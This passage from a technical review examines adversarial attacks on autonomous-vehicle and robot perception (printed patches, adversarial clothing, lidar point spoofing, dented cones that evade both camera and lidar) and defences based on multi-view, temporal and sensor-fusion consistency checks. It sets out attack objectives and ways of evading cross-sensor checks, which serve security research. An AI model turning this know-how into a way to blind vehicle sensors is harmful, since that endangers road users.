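| Transcender-MC | 71% | 33% |

Even the single-camera method often fooled all three cameras. If the cameras had failed independently, a method that fooled at least one of them 51% of the time would have fooled all three only about 1% of the time. Some of the excess over 1% arises because the results combine strong and weak patterns. ShapeShifter fooled all three cameras with 48% of its false people but almost none of its traffic lights or stop signs. The rest is probably common-mode failure, since the cameras recorded the same pattern and ran the same model.

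Transcender-MC's advantage came mostly from producing more working patterns. Of its patterns that fooled at least one camera, 46% fooled all three, compared with 43% of ShapeShifter's. The other 54% left the cameras disagreeing. A consistency check could have detected that, but the team didn't run one, and an attacker would choose the best pattern rather than an average one.

In the test, the screen was 1 to 2 metres away, so the outer cameras viewed it from 19° to 35° to the side. The viewing angles of front cameras differ much less when they record traffic 20 metres away, so a road would be easier for the attacker in this respect. But the short distance also made the patterns look very large. A picture 30 centimetres high at 2 metres looks as large as one 3 metres high at 20 metres.

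Răduţoiu and colleagues then displayed images of the patterns on rotated objects. On a traffic sign, 40% of Transcender-MC's false people fooled all three cameras, compared with 20% of ShapeShifter's. On a T-shirt, a shape neither method had used in training, the figures fell to 15% and 3.9%.

### Merging the views before comparing them

Some systems merge the pictures from several cameras inside one network, which returns a single list of objects, so there are no separate lists to compare. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered!*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) attacked such a network, MVDeTr, on the seven-camera Wildtrack recordings.

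MVDeTr projects visual features from all seven pictures onto a shared map of the ground. For each position on the map, it selects a few other positions, which may come from any view, and mixes in their features. Alam and colleagues call the selected positions pointers. The mixing helps when one camera's view is blocked, but it also lets a patch in one view affect results from the others.

Their simplest attack on the network uses one kind of patch, which draws the pointers to itself. Let $p_q$ be a position on the map, $\Delta p_{qk}$ the offset of its $k$-th pointer, $A_{qk}$ the weight of that pointer and $T$ the patch's position. In simplified form, the attacker solves

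$$\min_\delta\;\sum_{q,k}\lVert p_q+\Delta p_{qk}-T\rVert^2-\sum_{q,k}A_{qk}-L_{\text{model}}$$

The first term is small when the pointers lead to the patch. The other two reward large weights and large detection errors. A second version uses two patches. One redirects pointers to the other, which contains the pattern that causes the errors.

The second version reduced MVDeTr's accuracy score to 0% with two patches in each view, each 32 pixels wide in a 1,280-by-720 picture. The score subtracts missed people and false detections from the number of real people, so a detector that finds nobody scores zero. The attacks also worked with patches in only some of the views, even when the redirecting patches and the error-causing patches were in different views.

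This is a serious weakness, but the test favoured the attacker. Alam and colleagues had full access to the network, added the patches digitally and chose their positions in each picture, whereas where a real object appears depends on the positions of the object and the camera. They suggest that two physical patches could work together if one were on a T-shirt and the other on a bag or tent.

Răduţoiu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a patch optimised for a single-view detector did poorly against a multi-view one. Merging views can therefore protect against patches designed for one camera, but it can also give an attacker who knows the network new ways to attack. Running a separate detector for each camera and then comparing their results would at least prevent a patch in one view from affecting detection in another.

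### AD²: learning what consistent pictures look like

A comparison between cameras doesn't need hand-written geometry. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, trained a small network to recognise attacks from six pictures: the left, centre and right views at two moments a twentieth of a second apart. It works in four steps:

1. An image network reduces each picture to 64 numbers.
2. A second network compares the three views from each moment.
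3. A third compares the two moments.
4. A final layer classifies the current pictures as normal or as one of three attacks.

All three attacks falsify the camera's signal, whereas a printed patch leaves it accurate. Poltergeist uses sound to blur the picture, as the trigger for TPatch does. SNAL, a digital attack, adds faint patterns that make a detector report nonexistent objects. The third attack uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the picture.

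The team first measured the damage on one simulated route of 1.1 kilometres, using a driving system called Transfuser. Continuous blur reduced its driving score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring about two frames a second was enough to cause two collisions and lower the score to 36. Transfuser combines cameras with lidar, which the attacks didn't touch, so an accurate second sensor didn't prevent the crashes.

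AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. It has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample. CyberDet, an existing detector with about 20 times as many parameters, classified 98.1% correctly.

AD²'s perfect score doesn't establish that it relies on consistency. The training and test data contained the same three attacks, and blur or coloured strips may be recognisable in a single picture. Many test samples also had the attack at both moments, so the two could agree. Sahu and colleagues don't report results without the view comparison or the time comparison, which would show how much each contributes.

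The test included 1,780 normal samples from one route and produced no false alarms on them. The underlying false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, which is one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second.

The team didn't test an adaptive attack. They argue that an attacker would need extremely precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disrupt. This is plausible for two of the attacks, but not for SNAL, where the attacker edits the image directly. A printed patch doesn't need a precise signal either. AD² has no category for patches, and the tests give no evidence that it would detect one.

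### AdvSerial: clothing that works over many frames

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, computed a pattern for clothing that hides the wearer from surveillance cameras. They optimised it on a 3D model of a moving person, from many angles and over sequences of eight frames. For each frame $t$, a score $\hat S_t$ is close to 1 when the detector's confidence falls below its cut-off and close to 0 otherwise. The attacker minimises

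$$L_{\text{serial}}=1-\frac{\sum_t w_t\hat S_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weight $w_t$ grows with the number of consecutive frames in which the person has been hidden. At one simple setting, being detected after seven hidden frames is penalised eight times as heavily as being detected at the start. The optimiser therefore favours long, unbroken gaps in detection, which give a check over time less to flag.

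In physical tests, the clothing hid people from YOLOv5 in 392 of 525 images, or 74.7%. The detector found a standing person in 8.7% of frames but a walking one in 35.6%, because the walker's limbs covered and folded the pattern. In simulation, the loss over consecutive frames raised the success rate by only 2.7 percentage points when added on its own.

The team also tested the pattern on Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that combines several cameras and earlier frames. The test was digital and used a small part of nuScenes:

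| Pattern | People missed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| AdvReal | 36.2% | 57.6% |
| AdvTshirt | 64.6% | 54.5% |
| AdvSerial | 65.8% | 51.9% |

Sparse4D-v3 missed 36% of people even without an attack. AdvSerial made it miss about 47% of those it would otherwise have found, so combining views and frames did not stop the attack. AdvTshirt, an older pattern designed for single-camera detectors, was almost as effective. Huang and colleagues say AdvReal failed because its effect varied between frames and the detector averaged it out. This explanation is incomplete, because AdvTshirt wasn't designed to be steady over time either, yet it worked.

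Sparse4D-v3 also combines its cameras without raising an alarm when they disagree, and the clothing might well have made them disagree. In physical tests from all around the wearer, versions optimised for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions but almost never from a few directions behind. A camera in one of those positions would detect a person whom the others miss. The team recommends overlapping cameras and checks between them, but says it hasn't tested AdvSerial against such a system.

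The clothing also failed against SiamRPN++, which follows a person by matching a stored picture and doesn't need a person detector. AdvSerial's success rate was 6.2%, compared with 4.6% for ordinary clothing. A system that ran both a person detector and a picture-matching tracker could flag when the detector lost someone the tracker was still following.

### Choosing where to look next

Unlike a fixed set of cameras, a robot can choose its next viewpoint. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents EAD, a system that does this with two networks. The first combines the current picture $o_t$ with a stored summary $b_{t-1}$ of earlier observations, and returns a label and an updated summary. The second, the policy, uses the summary to decide how to turn the camera. EAD repeats the process up to four times.

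In theory, the best policy of this kind picks the view that most reduces uncertainty about the true label $y$:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\big[H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two labels are equally likely, entropy is 1 bit. If the next view makes one of them 90% likely, entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so that view provides 0.53 bits of information.

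The formula has a weakness, because a confident false label also has low entropy. Wu and colleagues assume that patches make a scene unusually uncertain, but an attacker can optimise a patch for high confidence. Training reduces this problem by penalising wrong labels. Wu and colleagues trained EAD on patches of random noise so it wouldn't depend on the traits of a particular attack.

#### Face recognition and driving scenes

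The main test was face recognition with simulated 3D heads wearing adversarial glasses. An impersonation attack aims to make the system identify the wearer as a particular other person, while a dodging attack aims to stop it recognising the wearer. The team used 100 pairs of identities for each. The strongest standard attack, 3DAdv, optimises the pattern to work as the camera turns by up to 15° either way.

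| Attack | No defence | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, 3DAdv | 89% | 7.2% |
| Dodging, 3DAdv | 98% | 13.7% |
| Impersonation, adaptive | 100% | 8.3% |
| Dodging, adaptive | 100% | 22.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary faces rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.5%. To see which parts of EAD mattered, Wu and colleagues tested simpler versions against 3DAdv impersonation. A system that moved at random and combined the views without the learned summary was fooled 77% of the time. Adding the learned summary cut this to 31%. Replacing random movement with the policy cut it to 11%, and training on noise patches as well cut it to 7%. With random movement alone, an attack not designed to withstand changes of viewpoint succeeded only 4% of the time.

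The benefit was smaller in driving scenes. The team put patches on billboards in the Carla simulator to hide vehicles from a detector. One attack reduced mean average precision from 46.6 to 30.6 out of 100. EAD raised it to 39.4, recovering just over half of the loss.

#### Planning several views ahead

EAD's policy considers only the next view, and it sometimes returns to places it has already looked from. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a successor, REIN-EAD, to plan over up to 16 steps. It learns by trial and error, so it doesn't need a simulator through which the computer can trace gradients. After each move it receives the reward

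$$r_t=L(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\gamma L(\hat y_t,y)$$

where $L$ is the error of the predicted label $\hat y$, and $\gamma$, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. A move earns a reward if it reduces the error. Adding up the discounted rewards cancels all the intermediate errors and leaves $L(\hat y_0,y)-\gamma^H L(\hat y_H,y)$, where $H$ here is the number of moves. The policy can therefore accept an unhelpful view now if it leads to a better label at the end.

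| | EAD | REIN-EAD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary faces | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Impersonation, 3DAdv | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Dodging, 3DAdv | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Impersonation, worst adaptive case | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Dodging, worst adaptive case | 22.1% | 14.4% |

The longer plan made no clear difference against 3DAdv. The largest improvement, against adaptive dodging, was about eight of 100 pairs and could be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues also prove that planning ahead reduces uncertainty at least as much as the one-step policy does, but this follows almost directly because they define the longer plan as the one that reduces uncertainty most.

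#### How strong were the adaptive attacks?

An exact attack on EAD would take too much memory, because it would have to trace gradients through every picture and movement. Wu and colleagues instead optimised each patch to work on average over many possible movement policies. This makes the patch robust to changes of viewpoint, but it ignores how the patch can influence the policy. The policy chooses the next view based on a summary of pictures that contain the patch, so a stronger attack could try to keep the camera where the patch works best. The pointer attack on MVDeTr exploits a similar weakness by changing where the network gets its evidence.

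EAD also returns a label without raising an alarm, so an operator wouldn't learn that the first and fourth views had disagreed. A system could easily record the disagreement.

Looking again also takes time. A door camera can wait while someone turns their head, and a slow robot can stop and look from the side. A car at 30 mph covers 13 metres every second and has to stay in its lane, so it can turn a camera but has little choice of viewpoint.

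### Checking image points against the robot's own movement

A moving robot can also test whether the picture changes as expected when it moves. The check picks distinctive points in one picture, such as corners, and uses the robot's measured movement to predict where they should appear in the next. PhyScout is one such check, and *FlyTrap* lists it among the defences that its attack could evade.

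Suppose a sign is 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears $1000\times3/20=150$ pixels from the centre of the picture. After the car drives 1 metre forwards, the sign should be at $1000\times3/19\approx158$ pixels. If it is still at 150, either the picture or the measured movement is wrong.

Such a check is suited to detecting attacks that falsify a sensor's signal. An attacker who feeds an old recording into the camera would have to match it to the car's current speed and steering. A printed patch passes the check without any effort by the attacker, because it really is where it appears to be. Its corners move from 150 to 158 pixels with the rest of the sign, while the detector still returns the wrong label.

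The same geometry can expose some creating attacks if the check also considers size. A 40-centimetre-high picture of a person on a van parked 5 metres away looks as tall as a real 1.7-metre person 21 metres away. When the car moves 1 metre closer, the picture looks 25% taller, while the real person would look only 5% taller. The attacker can avoid this contradiction by printing the person life-size. A hiding patch doesn't cause it, because there is no detected person whose size can be checked.

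If a robot uses visual odometry, which calculates its movement from camera pictures, an attacker who can disturb the pictures may corrupt both the prediction and the observation it is checked against. A prediction based on wheel and inertial sensors is more independent of the pictures.

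## Camera and lidar together: attacks on one sensor and on both

Lidar gives a car information about the road that doesn't come from images. The sensor fires a laser pulse, measures the time $t$ until the reflection returns and calculates the distance as $d=ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reflection from an object 20 metres away returns after about 133 billionths of a second. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on lidar, that carmakers combine the two sensors because cameras record detailed colour and texture but estimate distance poorly, while lidar measures distance accurately but records no colour.

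A printed patch barely changes the shape that lidar measures. A sticker a fifth of a millimetre thick raises the surface by far less than lidar's own error, which is typically a centimetre or more. The ink may change the strength of the reflection, which some lidar networks use. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) classifies physical attacks by sensor and lists patches only against cameras. The attacks it lists against lidar use lasers or specially shaped objects.

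How much checking the camera against lidar helps a defender depends on the attacker's goal. If a patch hides a van from the camera, the lidar still returns points from the van. If a poster makes the camera detect a pedestrian, the lidar measures a flat panel. But if a sticker makes the camera classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the lidar can show only that there is a plate on a pole, which is true of both kinds of sign.

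### One answer or a disagreement

Fusing two sensors can hide a disagreement that a consistency check would detect. Suppose a patch lowers a camera network's confidence in a pedestrian to 0.05, while a lidar network gives 0.75. A system that averages the two scores gets 0.40, so with a detection threshold of 0.5 it misses the pedestrian. A consistency check that compares the scores finds a difference of 0.70 and raises an alarm.

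Designers fuse sensors at different stages. Data-level fusion adds information extracted from one sensor to the other sensor's input. Feature-level fusion uses separate networks to extract features from each sensor, then another network to combine the features into a single list of objects. Decision-level fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their lists by rules. Only decision-level fusion produces two lists that a defender can compare. In the other designs, a defender would have to add a lidar-only detector to get an independent second list.

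According to Guesmi and Shafique, all of these designs assume that at least one sensor will usually be right. A correct sensor helps only if the rules or learned weights give it enough influence over the result.

### A printed patch against fused detection

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six models that combine cameras and lidar, using only a patch in the camera's view. They explain with a small example why this can work. Let $a_j$ be features from the camera and $b_j$ features from the lidar. A simple fusion layer computes

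$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j+\sum_j v_{ij}\,b_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are learned weights. If a patch changes $a_1$ by $\Delta$, every fused feature $c_i$ changes by $w_{i1}\Delta$. The lidar's contribution stays correct, but the later layers receive only the sum.

The team first mapped where each model was most vulnerable. An optimiser could alter any part of the picture but was penalised for each area it altered, so it concentrated on the areas where changes lowered the detection scores most. For four models these areas were mainly the objects themselves, but for two versions of the BEVFusion model they covered the whole scene, including the empty road.

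Cheng and colleagues then tested patches in two places, using recordings from nuScenes. They digitally placed a 2-by-2.5-metre patch on the road, 7 metres in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. In another recording, they put a one-metre-square patch on the back of the vehicle ahead, covering about a ninth of it. The table gives mean average precision for the whole scene in the road test and the patched vehicle's average detection score in the vehicle test. The models discard objects that score below 0.3.

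| Fusion model | Whole scene: no patch | Whole scene: patch on road | Vehicle: no patch | Vehicle: patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |

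The patch on the road seriously degraded only the two BEVFusion models. For BEVFusion-PKU, the average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242, although the patch touched none of them. The patch on the vehicle worked against every model. The score of a camera-only model tested for comparison fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so accurate lidar data made surprisingly little difference.

BEVFusion's weakness probably comes from its image network. This network is a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, while most of the more robust models use a network that processes small neighbouring regions. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with the second type of network, its vulnerable areas shrank towards the objects. The choice of image network therefore affects security even when the lidar and the fusion method stay the same.

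These patches have a limited range. On the road, a larger patch of 3 by 5 metres reduced BEVFusion-PKU's precision by 59% to 71% at distances of 7 to 9 metres, but by only 0.3% at 10 metres. On a simulated vehicle, the one-metre patch kept DeepInteraction's score down to 0.146 at 15 metres, the longest distance tested. With a half-metre patch, the score recovered to 0.402 at 10 metres. A car approaching at speed might therefore detect the vehicle before the patch takes effect. Cheng and colleagues answer that cars often stand close together in queues and at junctions, where failing to detect the vehicle in front could cause a collision when traffic starts moving.

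For a physical test, the team printed the road patch and photographed three volunteers standing behind it. They put the photographs into 30 nuScenes frames and kept the original lidar data, which showed other pedestrians in similar positions. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. A flat sheet on the road would hardly have changed the lidar points, so combining the new photographs with existing lidar data weakens the test less than it might seem to. The test does not show what a tracker would have done over a whole approach.

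A separate lidar detector would probably have exposed these attacks, since the patch barely changes the lidar data. Cheng and colleagues accept that a mismatch between camera and lidar could raise an alarm, but point out that it would still be unclear which sensor to trust. They also say the attack does not carry over directly to Apollo or to Autoware, another open-source driving system, because both detect objects separately for each sensor and then merge the lists. In those systems the patch can corrupt only the camera's list, and the result depends on how much weight the merging rules give that list.

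### False lidar points that agree with the camera

An attacker can instead leave the camera alone and use a laser to add false lidar points. This is a good test of checks between sensors, although it isn't a patch attack. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first added points without regard to what the camera recorded. These attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion models. The fourth model, EPNET, was more vulnerable, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

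The team then placed the points to match the camera image. A camera's box around a car gives the car's direction but not its distance. The box therefore covers a pyramid of space, called a frustum, with its tip at the camera, and a cluster of points anywhere inside it lines up with the car in the image. In one example, 20 false points placed 7 metres behind a car moved its detected position, although the car itself had produced 238 points.

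Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, three using lidar alone and four using both sensors, without any knowledge of the detectors' internal workings. For almost every car 15 to 40 metres away, some combination of point count and distance produced a false object. This measure may overstate an attacker's success, because the attacker might not find the right combination in time, but the smallest successful attack needed fewer than 20 points on average for most detectors. At 35 metres, some combination also hid about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNET.

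LIFE checks camera and lidar data against each other by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE against their attack, but they argue that it would miss the attack because the false points land on a real car in the image. LIFE's developers had already reported that it often fails when false points are behind or very near a real object.

Checking size as well as direction would help in some cases. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high and 25 metres away is 60 pixels tall in the image. If false lidar points put it at 32 metres, it would have to be 1.92 metres high, which is plausible for a large SUV. At 50 metres, it would have to be 3 metres high, and the check could reject it, which would limit the attacker to smaller shifts.

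Smaller shifts can still be dangerous when they add up. In one recorded scene, ten clusters of false points over two seconds made a car 35 metres away appear to accelerate towards the vehicle under attack. The tracker compared each detection with its own prediction, accepted eight of the ten, and then predicted a collision in just over a second. In another scene, five clusters over one second made the car ahead seem to pull away, which could cause a vehicle with adaptive cruise control to speed up. The team also ran Apollo on recorded simulator data with false points added, and it braked hard for an object that wasn't there.

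The hardware experiments are less advanced than the simulations. The researchers moved false points smoothly behind a real car, but both the laser device and the target lidar were stationary. They had not yet shown that the laser could stay aimed at the lidar on a moving car.

Lidar data can also be checked for consistency over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses 20 earlier lidar frames to predict which squares of a ground map vehicles should occupy. Its system, 3D-TC2, raises an alarm if a detected car mostly covers squares predicted to be background. It detected over 98% of fake cars and ran 41 times a second, but each fake appeared in a single frame after a series of clean ones. A fake car that starts far away and approaches smoothly would enter the history used for the next prediction,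 much as a patch can contaminate ADAV's stored outputs.

### Changing shape and colour together

A solid object can mislead both camera and lidar without a laser. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a coloured object for the roof of a car, up to about 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre high. They optimised its shape and colours to hide the car underneath from MMF, a detector that fuses features from both sensors. The design was universal, meaning that it had to work on any car in the dataset. They tested it only digitally, using the same 3D model to render the object into the camera images and the lidar data.

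The team optimised the attack against one sensor's branch of the network at a time, so they could compare the two branches. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that the detector missed under attack. Xenith is a large set of recordings from North American cities.

| Detector | What the attacker optimised against | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | lidar | 31.9% | 23.8% |
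| Camera and lidar | nothing (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and lidar | lidar branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and lidar | camera branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and lidar | both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through lidar, but the camera images were easier to attack, and on Xenith the fused detector was more vulnerable than the one with lidar alone. Tu and colleagues counted a car as missed unless a predicted box overlapped its true position by at least 70%, so some "missed" cars may still have had a badly placed box that would make a following vehicle brake.

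The object also created false detections far behind the car. To combine the sensors, MMF pairs each lidar point with a pixel. A small error in this pairing can match a pixel affected by the rooftop object to a lidar point much further down the road, and the corrupted features can then make MMF detect a vehicle that isn't there.

Retraining reduced missed cars more than false objects. On Xenith, training on attacked examples and adding layers that filter the image features cut the share of missed cars from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the share of attacks that created a false object fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Precision on ordinary data dropped by less than one percentage point. Tu and colleagues warn that such training is specific to the kind of attack it includes.

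### One shape that neither sensor's network detects

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used shape alone. They left the colour unchanged so that the result would pass for an ordinary traffic cone with some dents. A dent shifts the points that lidar records, and it also changes the outline and shading in the camera's picture. The attack works in four steps:

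1. It starts with a 3D mesh of an ordinary cone and moves the mesh's corners slightly.
2. It simulates the lidar's laser pulses hitting the cone and renders the cone into a camera picture. The simulation uses the sensors' real positions on the car, so both descriptions show the same object from the correct places.
3. It runs the lidar and camera networks and adds up their confidence that an object is present.
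4. It traces the gradient of this sum back to the corners of the mesh, adjusts them and repeats.

In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{S'}\;\mathbb E_t\Big[C_{\text{lidar}}\big(t(S')\big)+C_{\text{camera}}\big(t(S')\big)+\lambda L_r(S',S)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert S'-S\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

$S$ is the ordinary cone and $S'$ the altered one. The two $C$ terms are the networks' confidence scores, and $t$ is a random position and rotation, as in EOT. The term $L_r$ keeps the surface smooth enough to print. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps each corner from moving more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

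Step 4 was difficult because Apollo's lidar network doesn't process points directly. Software first sorts them into grid cells and passes on totals such as the number of points per cell. A point is either in a cell or not, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing and gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced this jump with a steep but smooth curve. For a cell one metre wide with its centre at $u_m$, a point at $u$ counts as

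$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12\tanh\!\big(\mu(|u-u_m|-\tfrac12)\big)$$

which is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside. The constant $\mu$ sets how steep the edge is. Multiplying the values for the three dimensions tells the optimiser roughly how much of the point belongs to the cell.

With this trick, the gradient method produced a successful cone in 100% of scenes after 1,000 trials in each. A genetic algorithm, the kind of search that Yu and colleagues used against PhySense, succeeded in only 9% after 2,000 trials in each, and random dents of similar size succeeded in 8%. PhySense's good results against a genetic search therefore seem even less conclusive.

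#### Success against Apollo and Autoware

Apollo and Autoware merge finished object lists from each sensor, a design that Cheng and colleagues could not attack directly with a camera patch. Cao and colleagues combined two lidar networks from different versions of Apollo with two camera networks, one from Apollo and YOLOv3 from Autoware. They digitally placed each adversarial object 7 metres ahead in 100 KITTI scenes where the ordinary version was always detected. They counted an attack as successful only if both the lidar network and the camera network missed the object, so no rule for merging their lists could have recovered it.

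| Lidar network | Camera network | Cone or bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | cone: 100% | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLOv3 | bench: 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | cone: 100% | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLOv3 | bench: 100% | 97% |

The cone still succeeded in 76% of scenes when its corners could move no more than half a centimetre along each axis. At random positions between 5 and 35 metres away, the average success rate was over 95% with EOT and about 80% without it. Toy cars optimised for one pair of networks also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which version a car uses.

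#### Printed objects and simulated crashes

The team tested printed objects in two stages. In the first, early in the project, they drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar around a printed cube 75 centimetres wide. Apollo's older lidar network detected an ordinary box of that size in 84 of 99 frames, but the adversarial cube in only 1 of 108. The test did not include a camera.

After losing access to the car, they built a miniature road with a cone at about one-seventh scale, and recorded it with a phone camera and a smaller lidar. At 20 random positions, the system detected an ordinary cone 19 times, while both networks missed the adversarial one 18 times. That is a 90% miss rate, but with so few positions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The cone stood about 45 centimetres from the sensors, equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road, so the test didn't cover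 the earlier part of an approach. Guesmi and Shafique list a minimum range of one metre for that lidar, so the short distance may also have affected the data.

The team then put the cone in a driving simulator and let Apollo drive towards it at 30 km/h. Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. According to the logs, both networks missed the adversarial cone in every frame. The runs used one cone on one road and differed only slightly in timing and path, so they show that the failure is repeatable, but not that it would happen in other places.

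This is a common-mode failure because the sensors and their networks differ, but all their readings of the cone come from the same dented surface. A check that compares the two lists of detected objects finds no disagreement over the cone, because it is in neither list. Comparing frames doesn't help either, since the cone goes undetected in all of them.

The raw lidar data still contains points from the cone. At 7 metres, a cone one metre high spans about 8 degrees, enough for four beams of a lidar whose beams are 2 degrees apart. A simple rule would flag any solid surface well above the road, whether or not a trained network classifies the shape as an object. It would also flag drifting leaves and plastic bags, and Cao and colleagues did not test such a rule. They tested several image filters and retraining. The best filter reduced the attack success rate to 66% without harming ordinary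 detection, but the attack was not designed to survive the filter.

Another suggested defence is to add radar, or more cameras and lidars in different positions. More viewpoints would make the attacker's optimisation harder, but changing an object's shape can affect radar too.

### Counting how many sensors can be wrong

Theory on faulty sensors gives exact conditions under which extra readings help. Each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011), a paper on disaster-relief networks, states a standard rule for combining these intervals. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are faulty, the combined interval is the smallest one that covers every value found in at least $n-f$ of the reported intervals. It must contain the true value, because at least $n-f$ sensors are correct and all their intervals contain that value.

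Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a van as $20\pm1$, $20.5\pm1$ and $35\pm1$ metres, and at most one is corrupted. The intervals are 19 to 21, 19.5 to 21.5, and 34 to 36. At least two of them must contain the true distance, and only the first two overlap, so the van is between 19.5 and 21 metres away and the third sensor is wrong.

With only the first and third sensors, the rule requires support from just one reading, so the combined interval runs from 19 to 36 metres. This interval contains the true distance but is too wide to be useful, and nothing shows which sensor is wrong. A car with one camera and one lidar has the same problem whenever they disagree, unless it has other evidence.

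*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) expresses the requirement as $N-2q\ge1$, where $q$ of $N$ sensors are under attack. Any group of $N-q$ sensors then includes at least one unattacked sensor. The method measures how far each reading in such a group is from the group's average. In the example, the first two readings are each 0.25 metres from their average, while the readings in any pair that includes the third are at least 7.25 metres from theirs. A majority of unattacked sensors is enough for this method, but *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) notes that established worst-case guarantees for interval methods apply when no more than a third of the sensors are faulty.

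An attacker can avoid detection by making the false reading less extreme. If the third sensor reports $22\pm1$ instead of 35, its interval, 21 to 23, overlaps both of the others. The rule then can't identify the corrupted sensor, but the attack has little effect. The combined interval becomes 19.5 to 21.5, and its midpoint moves only 25 centimetres, from 20.25 to 20.5 metres. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee study attackers who want to stay undetected, and argue that an attacker's power depends on how much they know about the uncorrupted sensors' readings. On a shared network where sensors broadcast their measurements in turn, an attacker who controls the last sensor to transmit could adjust its reading to fit the others.

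The rule depends completely on $f$ being right. Suppose an object 20 metres away makes all three sensors report about 35 metres. The intervals overlap, but the combined interval excludes the true distance. The calculation is correct, but the defender allowed for one wrong sensor and all three are wrong.

For physical attacks, a defender should therefore count how many sensors one cause can affect. A car might have two cameras running one model and three lidars running another. If the car tolerates two corrupted sensors out of five, it can survive a patch that fools both cameras. A shape like the dented cone may corrupt all five. Adding two more lidars with the same network raises $n$ from five to seven, but the cone may then corrupt all seven. PercepGuard likewise lost the benefit of its extra sensors once the attacker controlled them.

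The theory also assumes that the sensors measure the same quantity. Camera and lidar both provide distances, though of very different quality, but only the camera can read a sign. When a patch hides a van, the camera provides no interval for it, so a check has to treat the missing detection as a reading. This is reasonable only if the camera should have been able to detect the van.

### Disagreements without an attack

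Camera and lidar often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as distance, and an attacker may exploit whatever disagreement the check has to tolerate. Guesmi and Shafique list lidars ranging from 16 beams over 30 degrees to 128 beams over 40 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away intercepts about one beam from the 16-beam lidar and six from the 128-beam lidar. With the coarser sensor, the camera may detect a pedestrian for whom the lidar has almost no points. A check that ignores distant disagreements for this reason will also ignore those caused by distant patches.

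A camera and a lidar can disagree even when there is no attack. Glass lets much of a laser pulse through and may reflect the rest away from the sensor, so a lidar can miss a glass wall or measure something behind it. A camera may detect the reflection of a car in a shop window. Rain can return false points to the lidar and leave drops on the camera's lens. At night, the camera may miss an unlit pedestrian, while the lidar works as well as it does by day. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus also produces a disagreement.

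Timing matters because a rotating lidar collects its points continuously, while a camera captures its picture in an instant, as Tu and colleagues explain. If a lidar point is 50 milliseconds older than the picture, a car crossing the road at 15 metres a second has moved 75 centimetres in between. If that car is 20 metres away and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, it shifts by about 38 pixels in the picture. Correcting for the movement of the car carrying the sensors is easy, but correcting for another car's movement requires an estimate of its speed, which may come from the sensors under attack.

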